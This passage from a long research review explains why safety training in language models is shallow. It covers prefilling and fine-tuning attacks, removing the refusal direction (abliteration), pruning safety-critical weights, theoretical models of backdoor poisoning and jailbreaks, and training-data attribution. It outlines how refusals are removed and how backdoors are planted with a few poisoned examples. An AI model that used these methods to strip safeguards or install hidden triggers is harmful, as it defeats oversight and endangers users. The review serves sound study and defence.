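where *h*₁ is the answer's first token. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the whole product is close to zero, even if the second factor is still 1. Such a model refuses in ordinary tests but will carry on with a harmful answer if anything gets it past the opening.

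Because a model's answer depends heavily on its opening words, a refusal is easy to sustain. Researchers forced the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. The models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining seldom go on to comply. Safety training can therefore achieve a lot just by making such openings likely. The safety-tuned Llama 2 began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

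Qi and colleagues also explain why safety training might affect only the start of an answer. People who write example refusals put them at the start, never halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, once the model's own answers nearly always open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings left to penalise.

An attacker who controls how the model produces text can get harmful answers from it by writing the first words of its answer. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and to 57.0% when the first 40 were.

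The same weakness helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. When the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training error was largest on the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

Harmless data had a similar effect. Ten updates on a summarisation dataset raised the harmful rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. Llama 2 had learned to open helpful answers with a cheerful stock phrase, whereas the new examples went straight to the answer. The team suggests that removing this phrase required large changes to the first tokens, which also disrupted refusals.

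### Training a model to recover from a bad start

If ordinary safety data covers only the opening of an answer, a developer could add examples that cover what comes later. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which the answer to a harmful request ends in a refusal, sometimes after a harmful opening. Half the time there was no harmful opening, and otherwise it was 1 to 100 tokens long. They fine-tuned the finished Llama 2 on these examples and mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers, which kept its other behaviour much the same.

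| Attack | Harmful answers, original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a string that breaks refusals (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst answer over many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on a summarisation dataset | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
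| Fine-tuning that plants a jailbreak backdoor (with trigger) | 90.9% | 80.0% |

Recovery training worked best against supplied openings, but those tests closely resembled the training. It gave much less protection against deliberate retraining. An attacker who retrained the model on 100 harmful examples could still get harmful answers to more than half of the requests, and a backdoor worked nearly as well as before. The team could add the recovery examples only after Meta's own safety training, and including them from the beginning might work better.

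A company that runs a fine-tuning service can also protect the first tokens directly. In the team's method, the service multiplies the usual weight update for each training token by 2σ(*β*(log *p*₀ − log *p*)), where *p*₀ is the original model's probability for that token, *p* is its current probability, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as *p* rises above *p*₀. A larger *β* makes it shrink sooner, so the team used large values for the first five tokens and a small one for the rest.

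With this constraint, the model fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% without it. The rate was 86.2% when the team used the small value for every token, which is strong evidence that most of the damage comes through changes to the first few tokens. Using a large value for every token kept the model safe but stopped it learning, and it scored 2.1% instead of 41.7% after training on mathematics problems. The constraint was less effective without a gradual increase in the learning rate over the first ten updates, with a harmful rate of 29.1%.

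More recent training methods can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the safety data in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the staged version suppressed the text by an average of 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. It also held up better when the answer was started for it with harmful text. How shallow the effect of safety fine-tuning is therefore seems to depend at least partly on the training method.

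*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker for the start of an assistant's turn partway through an answer and reads the model's activations there. The further into the answer the marker comes, the more clearly the activations separate harmful text from harmless text. Activations at the answer's ordinary tokens give a much weaker signal. So a model's activations can contain the information needed to stop a harmful answer, even when training hasn't taught the model to use that information partway through.

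### A direction that controls refusal

Researchers can treat a model's activations for one token at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a behaviour, as with the probe for sleeper agents.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged its activations for each group, at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. The difference between the two averages is a candidate direction:

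*r* = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Each combination of layer and token position gave one candidate. The team tested the candidates on other prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal with the fewest side effects.

To remove the direction, they replaced every activation vector *x* with *x* − (*r̂* · *x*)*r̂*, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. This deletes the part of *x* that lies along *r* and leaves the rest unchanged. The models then answered many harmful requests that they had previously refused. Adding *r* to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

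Permanently changing the weights can have the same effect as removing the direction each time the model runs. This is the basis of abliteration, which Russinovich's team used as a comparison. It requires harmful requests but no harmful answers or further training, and it cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. In the largest model of each family, scores on knowledge, science and mathematics tests stayed within 1.5 points of the originals, while scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

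The edit's effect depended on the model and the system prompt. The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 62.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but with only 4.4% when given Meta's default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. Llama 2 could evidently still avoid complying after the edit removed the direction that was supposed to control refusal. The edited 72-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 78.0% of requests with its own system prompt and 79.2% without it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the models differ in how they respond to system prompts generally.

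The refusal direction may also partly explain one kind of jailbreak. Using a small Qwen model, the team took 128 harmful requests and added a string that defeats refusals. Activations along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests, whereas a random string of the same length had little effect. The parts of the model that normally attend to the harmful instruction shifted their attention to the string. The team tested one string in one model, so the finding may not explain jailbreaks that people write by hand.

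### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues described their result as a proof that such a direction exists, but they were unsure whether it represents refusal itself or something else, such as harm or danger. Later studies found a more complicated structure.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation instead of averaging to search for directions that control refusal. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They found cones of such directions. A cone is the set of all combinations λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ of several perpendicular vectors, with no negative λ.

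Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one may change how later layers use another. The team therefore defined a stricter test of independence, under which removing one direction must not affect another, and found several directions that passed. This is good evidence that refusal does not depend on a single direction. But optimisation can select any vector that produces the desired effect, so the model may not use all of these directions when it refuses normally.

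*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions in a model's activations for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all the refusals share, with other features mostly affecting how the model words each kind. That would explain why a single direction can have such a large effect without being the whole mechanism of refusal.

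Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of an instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the formatting tokens after it cluster by whether the model will refuse. Leaving out those formatting tokens cut the refusal rate for harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and from 100.0% to 85.3% in Llama 2. An attack can therefore weaken refusal without making the model worse at recognising harm.

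### Models that reason before answering

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought, so its answer no longer has to depend on the first tokens it produces. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models. They gave each model 1,946 prompts, generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, and scored how fully the answers complied. Compliance varied much less among answers from the same chain than among answers from different chains, so the prompt alone did not always determine whether a model would comply.

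The team then chose prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning chain, cut the chains off after each sentence, and let the model continue from there. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often decided whether the model refused. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 (out of 1) over 15 continuations each. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was decided more gradually. OpenAI had trained that model to reason about safety rules, which may explain the difference, but it is also larger.

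Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably than in models without reasoning. Removing it also typically cut scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. They conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. They did not test any commercial models.

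Refusal can also fail at the end of a model's reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to predict from the activations whether a model would refuse. It reports that in several partly safety-trained reasoning models, the refusal signal was present during the reasoning but dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end the reasoning. More training examples of how to recognise harm might not help these models much, because the failure comes after recognition.

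### A small share of the weights

Activations show what a model computes on a given prompt, but fine-tuning changes the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to find the weights in Llama 2 that matter for refusal and little else. (This is a different team from the one behind *Jailbroken*.) They estimated the importance of each weight *w* as |*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*|, which approximates how much the error *L* would change if *w* were set to zero. They computed this score for refusals of harmful requests and again for ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored highly only for refusals.

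Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original model. Removing the weights most important for refusal, without sparing those that ordinary tasks also need, lowered accuracy to about 35%. So the 3% figure covers only the refusal weights that can be removed with fairly little loss of accuracy, and refusal also relies on weights that the model needs for other tasks.

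If those weights held all of the model's safety, freezing them should protect it from fine-tuning. The team tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples from Alpaca while holding the most safety-relevant weights fixed:

| Share of weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
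| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Even with two thirds of the weights frozen, 50 harmless examples were enough to undo most refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. (The success rates are far above the 16.1% that Qi's 2023 team measured after training on Alpaca, partly because Wei's team counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless.)

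Cutting out weights or deleting a direction involves no new training examples, so we can't infer from its success which examples would have the same effect, or how many it would take. The freezing experiment suggests that fine-tuning may not change the same weights. An attacker who can only plant text on the web also can't choose which weights to change.

### Old abilities under new training

A few examples may be enough to undo safety training if it leaves the unwanted abilities in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested this idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small models whose pretraining they controlled. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each example had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get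 the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

After this training, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*. But when the team had fine-tuned it with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the ability back. They call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability that is still there. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the underlying computation as well, so fine-tuning does not always add only a wrapper.

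The team also trained models to write short stories and then fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. They compared one of these models with a control whose pretraining data contained no twists. Both initially wrote twists in 12% of stories. After 30 updates on stories with twists, the model that had previously learned to write them did so in 56% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 updates, the rates were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 updates the control had caught up.

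This comparison is more direct evidence of a retained ability than the experiments on Llama 2, which had no control model that had never learned the harmful material. It fits the finding that ten examples can restore a model's willingness to help with hundreds of different harmful requests. But plot twists and letter counts are much simpler than the behaviours developers try to suppress in a large assistant, and Jain and colleagues did not test safety training itself.

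### Traits other than refusal

Refusal may be unusually easy to find and remove because refusals tend to use the same few phrases, they come at the start of an answer, and researchers can produce them with a list of harmful requests. Honesty has no standard wording and can matter anywhere in a conversation. In preliminary tests by Arditi's team, removing the refusal direction did not seem to change a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal, so other effects of the models' training probably don't depend on that direction. Emergent misalignment changes a model's other behaviour and can leave its refusals intact.

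Detecting a trait inside a model is also different from removing it. Probes could detect when Anthropic's sleeper agents were about to misbehave, but deleting the direction a probe used would not necessarily have removed the backdoor. In Llama 2, Wei's team found that more than half of the attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier tokens) carried enough information to separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads disabled refusal less effectively than removing the weights the team had isolated.

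## Mathematical models of why little data can be enough

An experiment can show that a few examples were enough to plant or undo a behaviour, but it may not show why. Some researchers have therefore studied models simple enough to solve exactly, with results that follow from stated assumptions. These models cover different failures, including planted triggers, jailbreaks and the loss of safety training, and their predictions about the effect of clean data differ.

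### A trigger with a weight of its own

A one-layer classifier is enough to illustrate why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share. It is far simpler than any language model. Suppose it decides whether to comply with a request by adding up weighted features, and complies if the total is positive:

score = *w* · *x* + *v* · *t*

Here *t* is 1 if the request contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, *v* is the trigger's weight, and *x* and *w* are all the other features and their weights. With the usual loss for a yes-or-no decision, one training example changes the trigger's weight by

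Δ*v* = *η* · *y* · (1 − *p*) · *t*

where *η* is the learning rate, *y* is +1 if the example is labelled "comply" and −1 if it is labelled "refuse", and *p* is the probability the classifier already gives to the right label. For a clean example *t* is 0, so *v* doesn't change. A million clean examples leave it exactly where it was, whether they come before, between or after the poisoned ones.

Suppose a harmful request scores −4 without the trigger, so the classifier refuses about 98% of the time. With the trigger, the classifier becomes more likely to comply than refuse once the trigger's weight *v* passes 4. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the other weights held fixed, that takes about 50 poisoned examples, regardless of how many clean examples are in the training data.

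Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove something similar for linear models and for some simple neural networks. Earlier proofs required either a lot of poison or an attacker who knew all the clean data. Under their conditions, one poisoned example is enough, and the attacker needs only general facts such as the size of the dataset and the training settings. But the example has to be strong. For a linear classifier, its length as a vector must satisfy

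*r* > ½ (*nτR* + √(*n*²*τ*²*R*² + 4/*C*))

where *n* is the number of clean examples, *R* is the greatest length of a clean input, *τ* limits how closely any clean input lines up with the poisoned one, and *C* sets how much training cares about errors compared with keeping the weights small.

If the clean inputs don't overlap with the poison at all, *τ* is 0 and the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*C*, however large the dataset is. With any fixed nonzero overlap, the required strength grows roughly in proportion to *n*, so a single example is enough only if the attacker makes it stronger as the dataset grows. An attacker can do this with a row of numbers, but it's unclear what it would mean to make a text document a thousand times stronger.

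Peinemann and colleagues also prove that if the clean data doesn't vary in the poison's direction, the poisoned linear model behaves exactly like an unpoisoned one on clean inputs. They do not study whether a filter would detect the poisoned example.

### How real networks depart from the illustration

A language model represents a trigger with features that it also uses for other text, so training on clean examples changes some of the same weights.

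Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a model that includes this overlap. Its clean inputs vary at random in every direction, including the trigger's, so clean data does limit the trigger's weight. Let *π* be the share of one class that the attacker poisons and *α* the strength of the trigger. Against a linear classifier, the attacker must increase *α* as *π*^(−1/2) when *π* shrinks. Adding a unit tuned to the trigger's direction lowers this to *π*^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the classifier that learns features. In tests on small image datasets, a weaker trigger was also enough against networks that learned features, at every poison rate.

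Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues reported. It helps explain why a very small share of poisoned data can be enough. But for a trigger of fixed strength, both formulas imply a minimum share, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow with the dataset. That number can stay constant only if clean data hardly varies in the trigger's direction, which the one-layer illustration assumes.

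*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) also finds that attacks work best in directions where the clean data varies least. This implies that a string that never occurs in ordinary text should make an excellent trigger, but Hu's agents responded far more often to a file path containing a company's name than to a rare string. A language model has to learn to represent a string before it can attach a behaviour to it, and these theories leave out that step.

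The illustration also wrongly predicts that a backdoor will last forever under clean training. One reason backdoors fade is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. But with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, 10,000 steps would shrink an otherwise untouched weight by only about 10%. Changes to shared features are probably a bigger cause of forgetting, and would explain why Souly's language-switch backdoor faded within a couple of thousand steps.

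A backdoor can disappear while the poisoned examples are still in the training data. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of a small Gemma model on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the model learned the backdoor in all nine runs, but lost it in six of them between the 7th and 16th pass through the same data. The backdoor survived in all nine runs that trained only a small set of added weights, but those runs used a different learning rate.

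Other evidence supports the illustration's main prediction. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that use software tools, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The share of poisoned data had no consistent relationship with success. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is weak evidence about datasets with a million clean examples.

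The *SilentCall* runs differed from the illustration. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed, and extra poison beyond the threshold didn't make the backdoor stronger. The clean examples also mattered, because they kept the bad behaviour from appearing without the trigger. The illustration leaves out this effect because it follows only the trigger's weight, while poisoned examples change the other weights too.

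### How clean data moves the credit to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues use a regression model to explain why some poison does almost nothing until a developer adds similar clean data. The model has two features, a task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (a user's name). Let *b* be the amount of the planted behaviour that the model credits to the task, and *g* the amount it credits to the trigger. If the poisoned examples show the behaviour at a level of 1, training in effect minimises

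*P*(1 − *b* − *g*)² + *qNb*² + *ab*² + *cg*²

*P* is the number of poisoned examples. Each contains both the task and the trigger, so the first term depends only on the sum of *b* and *g*. *N* is the number of clean examples, which contain the task but not the behaviour, so they push *b* towards zero. The number *q*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one.

The last two terms penalise the model for moving away from where it started. Clarke and colleagues assume that *c* is much larger than *a*. A network represents a whole task more strongly than it represents one name, so linking the behaviour to the task takes a smaller change to its weights.

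The solution for the trigger's credit is

*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

An everyday question contains no list of numbers, so only *g* affects the answer. These are the results with the constants Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (*q*) | Behaviour credited to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3.2% |
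| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 62.6% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76.0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6.2% |

When all the training data is poisoned, training links the behaviour to the task rather than the trigger because the penalty for doing so is 30 times smaller (50 against 1,500). Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same task raises that penalty from 50 to 5,050, so most of the credit for the behaviour moves to the trigger. Unrelated clean data doesn't raise the penalty and has no effect. With only 100 poisoned examples, the trigger's credit can't exceed 6.25%, however much clean data is added.

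Activations measured in two of the Qwen students fit this explanation. Clarke and colleagues first found the direction in which the original model's activations move when it is told to answer in German. In a student trained only on poison, the activations moved slightly in that direction, by 100 units for the trigger name and 51 for other names, although the student never answered in German. In a student trained on the mixture, they moved 600 units in that direction for the trigger name, and the shift for other names was almost at right angles to it.

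The regression model fails in other cases. It predicts that poison alone will never work, yet the small Gemma model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without clean ones. It also predicts that adding more of both kinds of data will always strengthen the backdoor. When the team used lists from a misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples produced misaligned answers 70% of the time, but 150,000 of each produced them only 26% of the time. With the constants above, the formula predicts a rise from 75% to 98%, and no other positive constants would make it predict a fall.

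The formula also leaves out the training algorithm, which can determine the outcome. When the team replaced the usual optimizer with a simpler one in the Gemma experiment, the model never answered in German at any of three learning rates. The formula's constants were not measured from a real network, so it mainly explains the shape of the results. A stronger test would estimate *a* and *c* from a few mixtures and use them to predict the results of others.

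### A rare bad component that a prompt can bring out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a different kind of model to explain jailbreaks. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one:

*P* = *α* · *P*(bad) + (1 − *α*) · *P*(good)

Before anyone has typed a prompt, the bad component has weight *α*. The components might correspond to different kinds of text in the training data. Safety training makes *α* small, but a prompt can change the weights. If a prompt *s* is more typical of the bad component, the odds in favour of that component become

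*α*/(1 − *α*) × *P*(*s* | bad)/*P*(*s* | good)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose each sentence of the prompt supplies 2 nats of evidence, so it is *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely under the bad component. If *α* is 0.001, the bad component reaches even odds after about 3.5 sentences. If *α* is 0.000001, it takes about 7 sentences. So if safety training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about 3.5 more sentences.

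The full theorem guarantees more than even odds. It says that some prompt of length

(1/*β*) · (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

makes the model's behaviour nearly as bad as the bad component's, to within *ε* on a scale from −1 to 1. Here *β* is the evidence per sentence. With *β* = 2 and *ε* = 0.1, the two cases above need about 5.3 and 8.8 sentences.

The same approach gives the extra prompt length an attacker needs to overcome some defences. If the developer puts a fixed set of good instructions before the conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer samples *n* answers and shows only the best, the required length grows by just (log *n*)/*β*, or about 2.3 sentences for 100 answers.

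To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable, and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. When they gave the original model text written by the copy, the original's predictions moved towards the copy's. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what their fitted curve implied. Across their experiments, they estimate log 1/*α* at 18 to 30 and *β* at 5 to 20. Those values would make the bad component rarer than one in 60 million, but about one to six sentences would still be enough to bring out its behaviour.

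These experiments show that bad text in a prompt can lead the model to produce more bad text. They don't show that the original model contained a separate bad component, because the team had to create the stand-in by fine-tuning. They also tested disagreeable and anti-immigration statements rather than whether the model would help with harmful requests.

The theorem assumes that the two components stay distinguishable, so that each new sentence adds evidence. If the first sentence added 2 nats of evidence, the second 1, the third two thirds and so on, the attacker would need 18 sentences when *α* is 0.001 and about 560 when it is 0.000001. Many-shot jailbreaking seems closer to this case, since attackers needed up to hundreds of examples and each additional one helped less.

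Training might also remove the bad component altogether, making *α* zero. The theorem requires a component that keeps behaving badly after any prompt, and a language model can lack one even though it normally gives every possible sentence at least a tiny probability. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 works against such a component by teaching the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. This training did not stop every attack on Llama 2, but if it had, more harmful text in the prompt would not have to lead to more harmful answers.

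Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, because their estimate of *β* was about five times as high for the chat model as for the model before alignment. If safety training cut *α* from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised *β* from 2 to 10, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from about 3.5 sentences to about 2.

### A pull back towards the larger dataset

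Wolf's mixture doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't explain why a little retraining undoes safety. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation based on compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token to which the model assigns probability *p* needs only −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model on several datasets is then like finding a single code that keeps their total compressed length short, and the largest dataset has the most influence on that code.

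Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a third dataset that is smaller still. If the pretraining dataset is *k* times the size of the alignment dataset, then adding a little of the third changes the model's compression of the alignment data *k* times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Going by the token counts for SmolLM3, *k* would be about 300. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

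The theorem doesn't fully support the conclusion Ji and colleagues draw. It assumes the model learns all three datasets together, whereas harmful fine-tuning comes after all other training. The result also doesn't depend on whether the third dataset is harmful, so it can't explain why ten harmful examples damaged refusals far more than thousands of harmless ones. The proof assumes that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed pattern, an assumption they name as the main theoretical limitation.

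Ji and colleagues define their normalised compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they read it as worse compression. Proving that this value rises therefore doesn't clearly show that the model loses its alignment, and the case for their explanation rests mostly on the experiments.

One set of experiments used three successive versions of a model, saved during fine-tuning. The experiments compared the error when training a later version on an earlier one's answers with the error when training the earlier version on the later one's answers. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. But the gap was often tiny on the safety data (0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case). The two directions also used different starting models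 and different texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others, so the lower error may not reflect a pull towards pretraining.

The other experiments come closer to harmful fine-tuning. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The team saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

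The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, as the compression argument would predict. The pattern persisted with DPO and, on film reviews, when the team trained on negative examples before positive ones. Extensive earlier training may therefore make any behaviour learned later, good or bad, easier to reverse.

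However, the second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour, so a model could have got worse without any pull from its pretraining. Retraining on harmless data is a better test, because that data doesn't directly teach bad behaviour. In Qi's experiments, Llama 2 became less safe after training on everyday instructions, which gives some support to the idea of a pull from pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* also supports it to some extent, since filtering the pretraining data made models harder to retrain.

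### Why the results don't extend to frontier models

Most of the supporting experiments used language models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, or much smaller classifiers. Ji and colleagues also found their pattern in one 72-billion-parameter model, but only for film reviews. None of the mathematical models describes all the training stages of a frontier assistant or includes the separate classifiers that might block a harmful answer.

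The proofs by Peinemann's and Wolf's teams show that a suitable poisoned example or prompt exists when their assumptions hold. Using them to make a prediction about a particular frontier model would require measuring quantities such as the overlap between clean data and a trigger, or the weight of a bad component. Outsiders can't measure these without access to the model and its data, and even a developer may have no way to isolate the component that Wolf's theorem requires.

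The theories also predict different rates at which the amount of poison needed would grow with the dataset, so they can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would still be enough in a frontier model's training data.

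## Tracing a failure to particular training data

The experiments and theories so far concern how known training data affects a model. An investigator usually starts instead with a finished model that misbehaves, and has to find which of the billions of documents in its training data are responsible. Methods that try to do this are called training data attribution.

### What it means for data to cause a failure

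The usual definition is a counterfactual. Some examples caused a failure if the failure would have disappeared had the developer removed them and trained the model again in the same way. If *D* is the training data, *S* is the set of suspected examples and *f* is a measure of the failure, such as the share of harmful requests the model answers, then

effect of *S* = average *f* after training on *D* − average *f* after training on *D* without *S*

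Each average covers several training runs because results can vary by chance. The success rate of Hu's backdoor, for example, varied enormously between random seeds. Someone who compared one run with the suspected data and one without it could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the data.

Redundant data is a problem for this definition. Suppose a corpus contains 500 poisoned documents and 250 are enough to install a backdoor. Removing any 100 of them leaves the backdoor in place, so by this definition no group of 100 has an effect, although the 500 together are the whole cause. Adding the suspected documents to clean data is a useful test in such cases. If the failure appears, the documents are sufficient to cause it, even if none of them is individually necessary.

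A failure can also depend on a combination of data. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned number lists made a model answer in German only after the team added clean lists. Removing either group would have ended the behaviour, so by the counterfactual definition the clean lists caused it too. The definition can therefore include data that no one would want to blame for the failure.

Evidence that particular data caused a failure comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

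1. Planted data with an unpoisoned control. The experimenter adds the data and trains a matching model without it. Hu's unpoisoned agents never produced the planted command, which leaves little room for another explanation.
2. Retraining with existing data removed or added. This tests the counterfactual directly, but the removed examples usually differ from the rest in several ways at once, such as topic, length and tone, so it may be unclear which difference mattered.
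3. An estimate of what retraining would do, calculated from the trained model.
4. A resemblance between the failure and some of the training text.

Resemblance between an output and a training example is weak evidence that the example caused the output, because a large corpus contains something similar to almost any output. Training data can also cause outputs it doesn't resemble, as with the number lists, which contained no German.

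### Influence functions

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every suspicious document. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result from the model that already exists. If training gave an example *z* slightly more weight, the behaviour *f* would change at the rate

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

*L*(*z*) is the model's error on *z*, and ∇*L*(*z*) lists how fast that error changes as each of the model's weights changes. ∇*f* lists the same rates for the behaviour. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average error on all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, makes the estimated change in the weights larger in directions where that average error rises slowly and smaller where it rises sharply. Dividing the influence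 by *N* estimates the effect of adding one more copy of *z* to *N* training examples, and reversing the sign of the result estimates the effect of removing *z*.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight *θ*, its training examples are the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, and its error on an example *z* is (*θ* − *z*)². Training sets *θ* to the average of the examples, which is 1. If the behaviour *f* is *θ* itself, then ∇*f* = 1. The second derivative of the error is 2, so *H*⁻¹ = ½. For the example 4, ∇*L* = 2 × (1 − 4) = −6, so the influence of that example is −1 × ½ × (−6) = 3.

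Removing that example should therefore change *θ* by −3/4, from 1 to 0.25. Retraining on the three zeros gives 0, so the estimate has the right direction but misses a quarter of the change. The estimate is more accurate when each example has less weight in the average. With 99 zeros and one 100, the average is again 1, the estimated change is −0.99 and the true change is −1.

The calculation is much harder for a language model. With 7 billion weights, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Developers of large models normally stop training before that point, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well.

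### What the estimates found in large models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way had 300 million. The paper's approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of *H* from much smaller tables.

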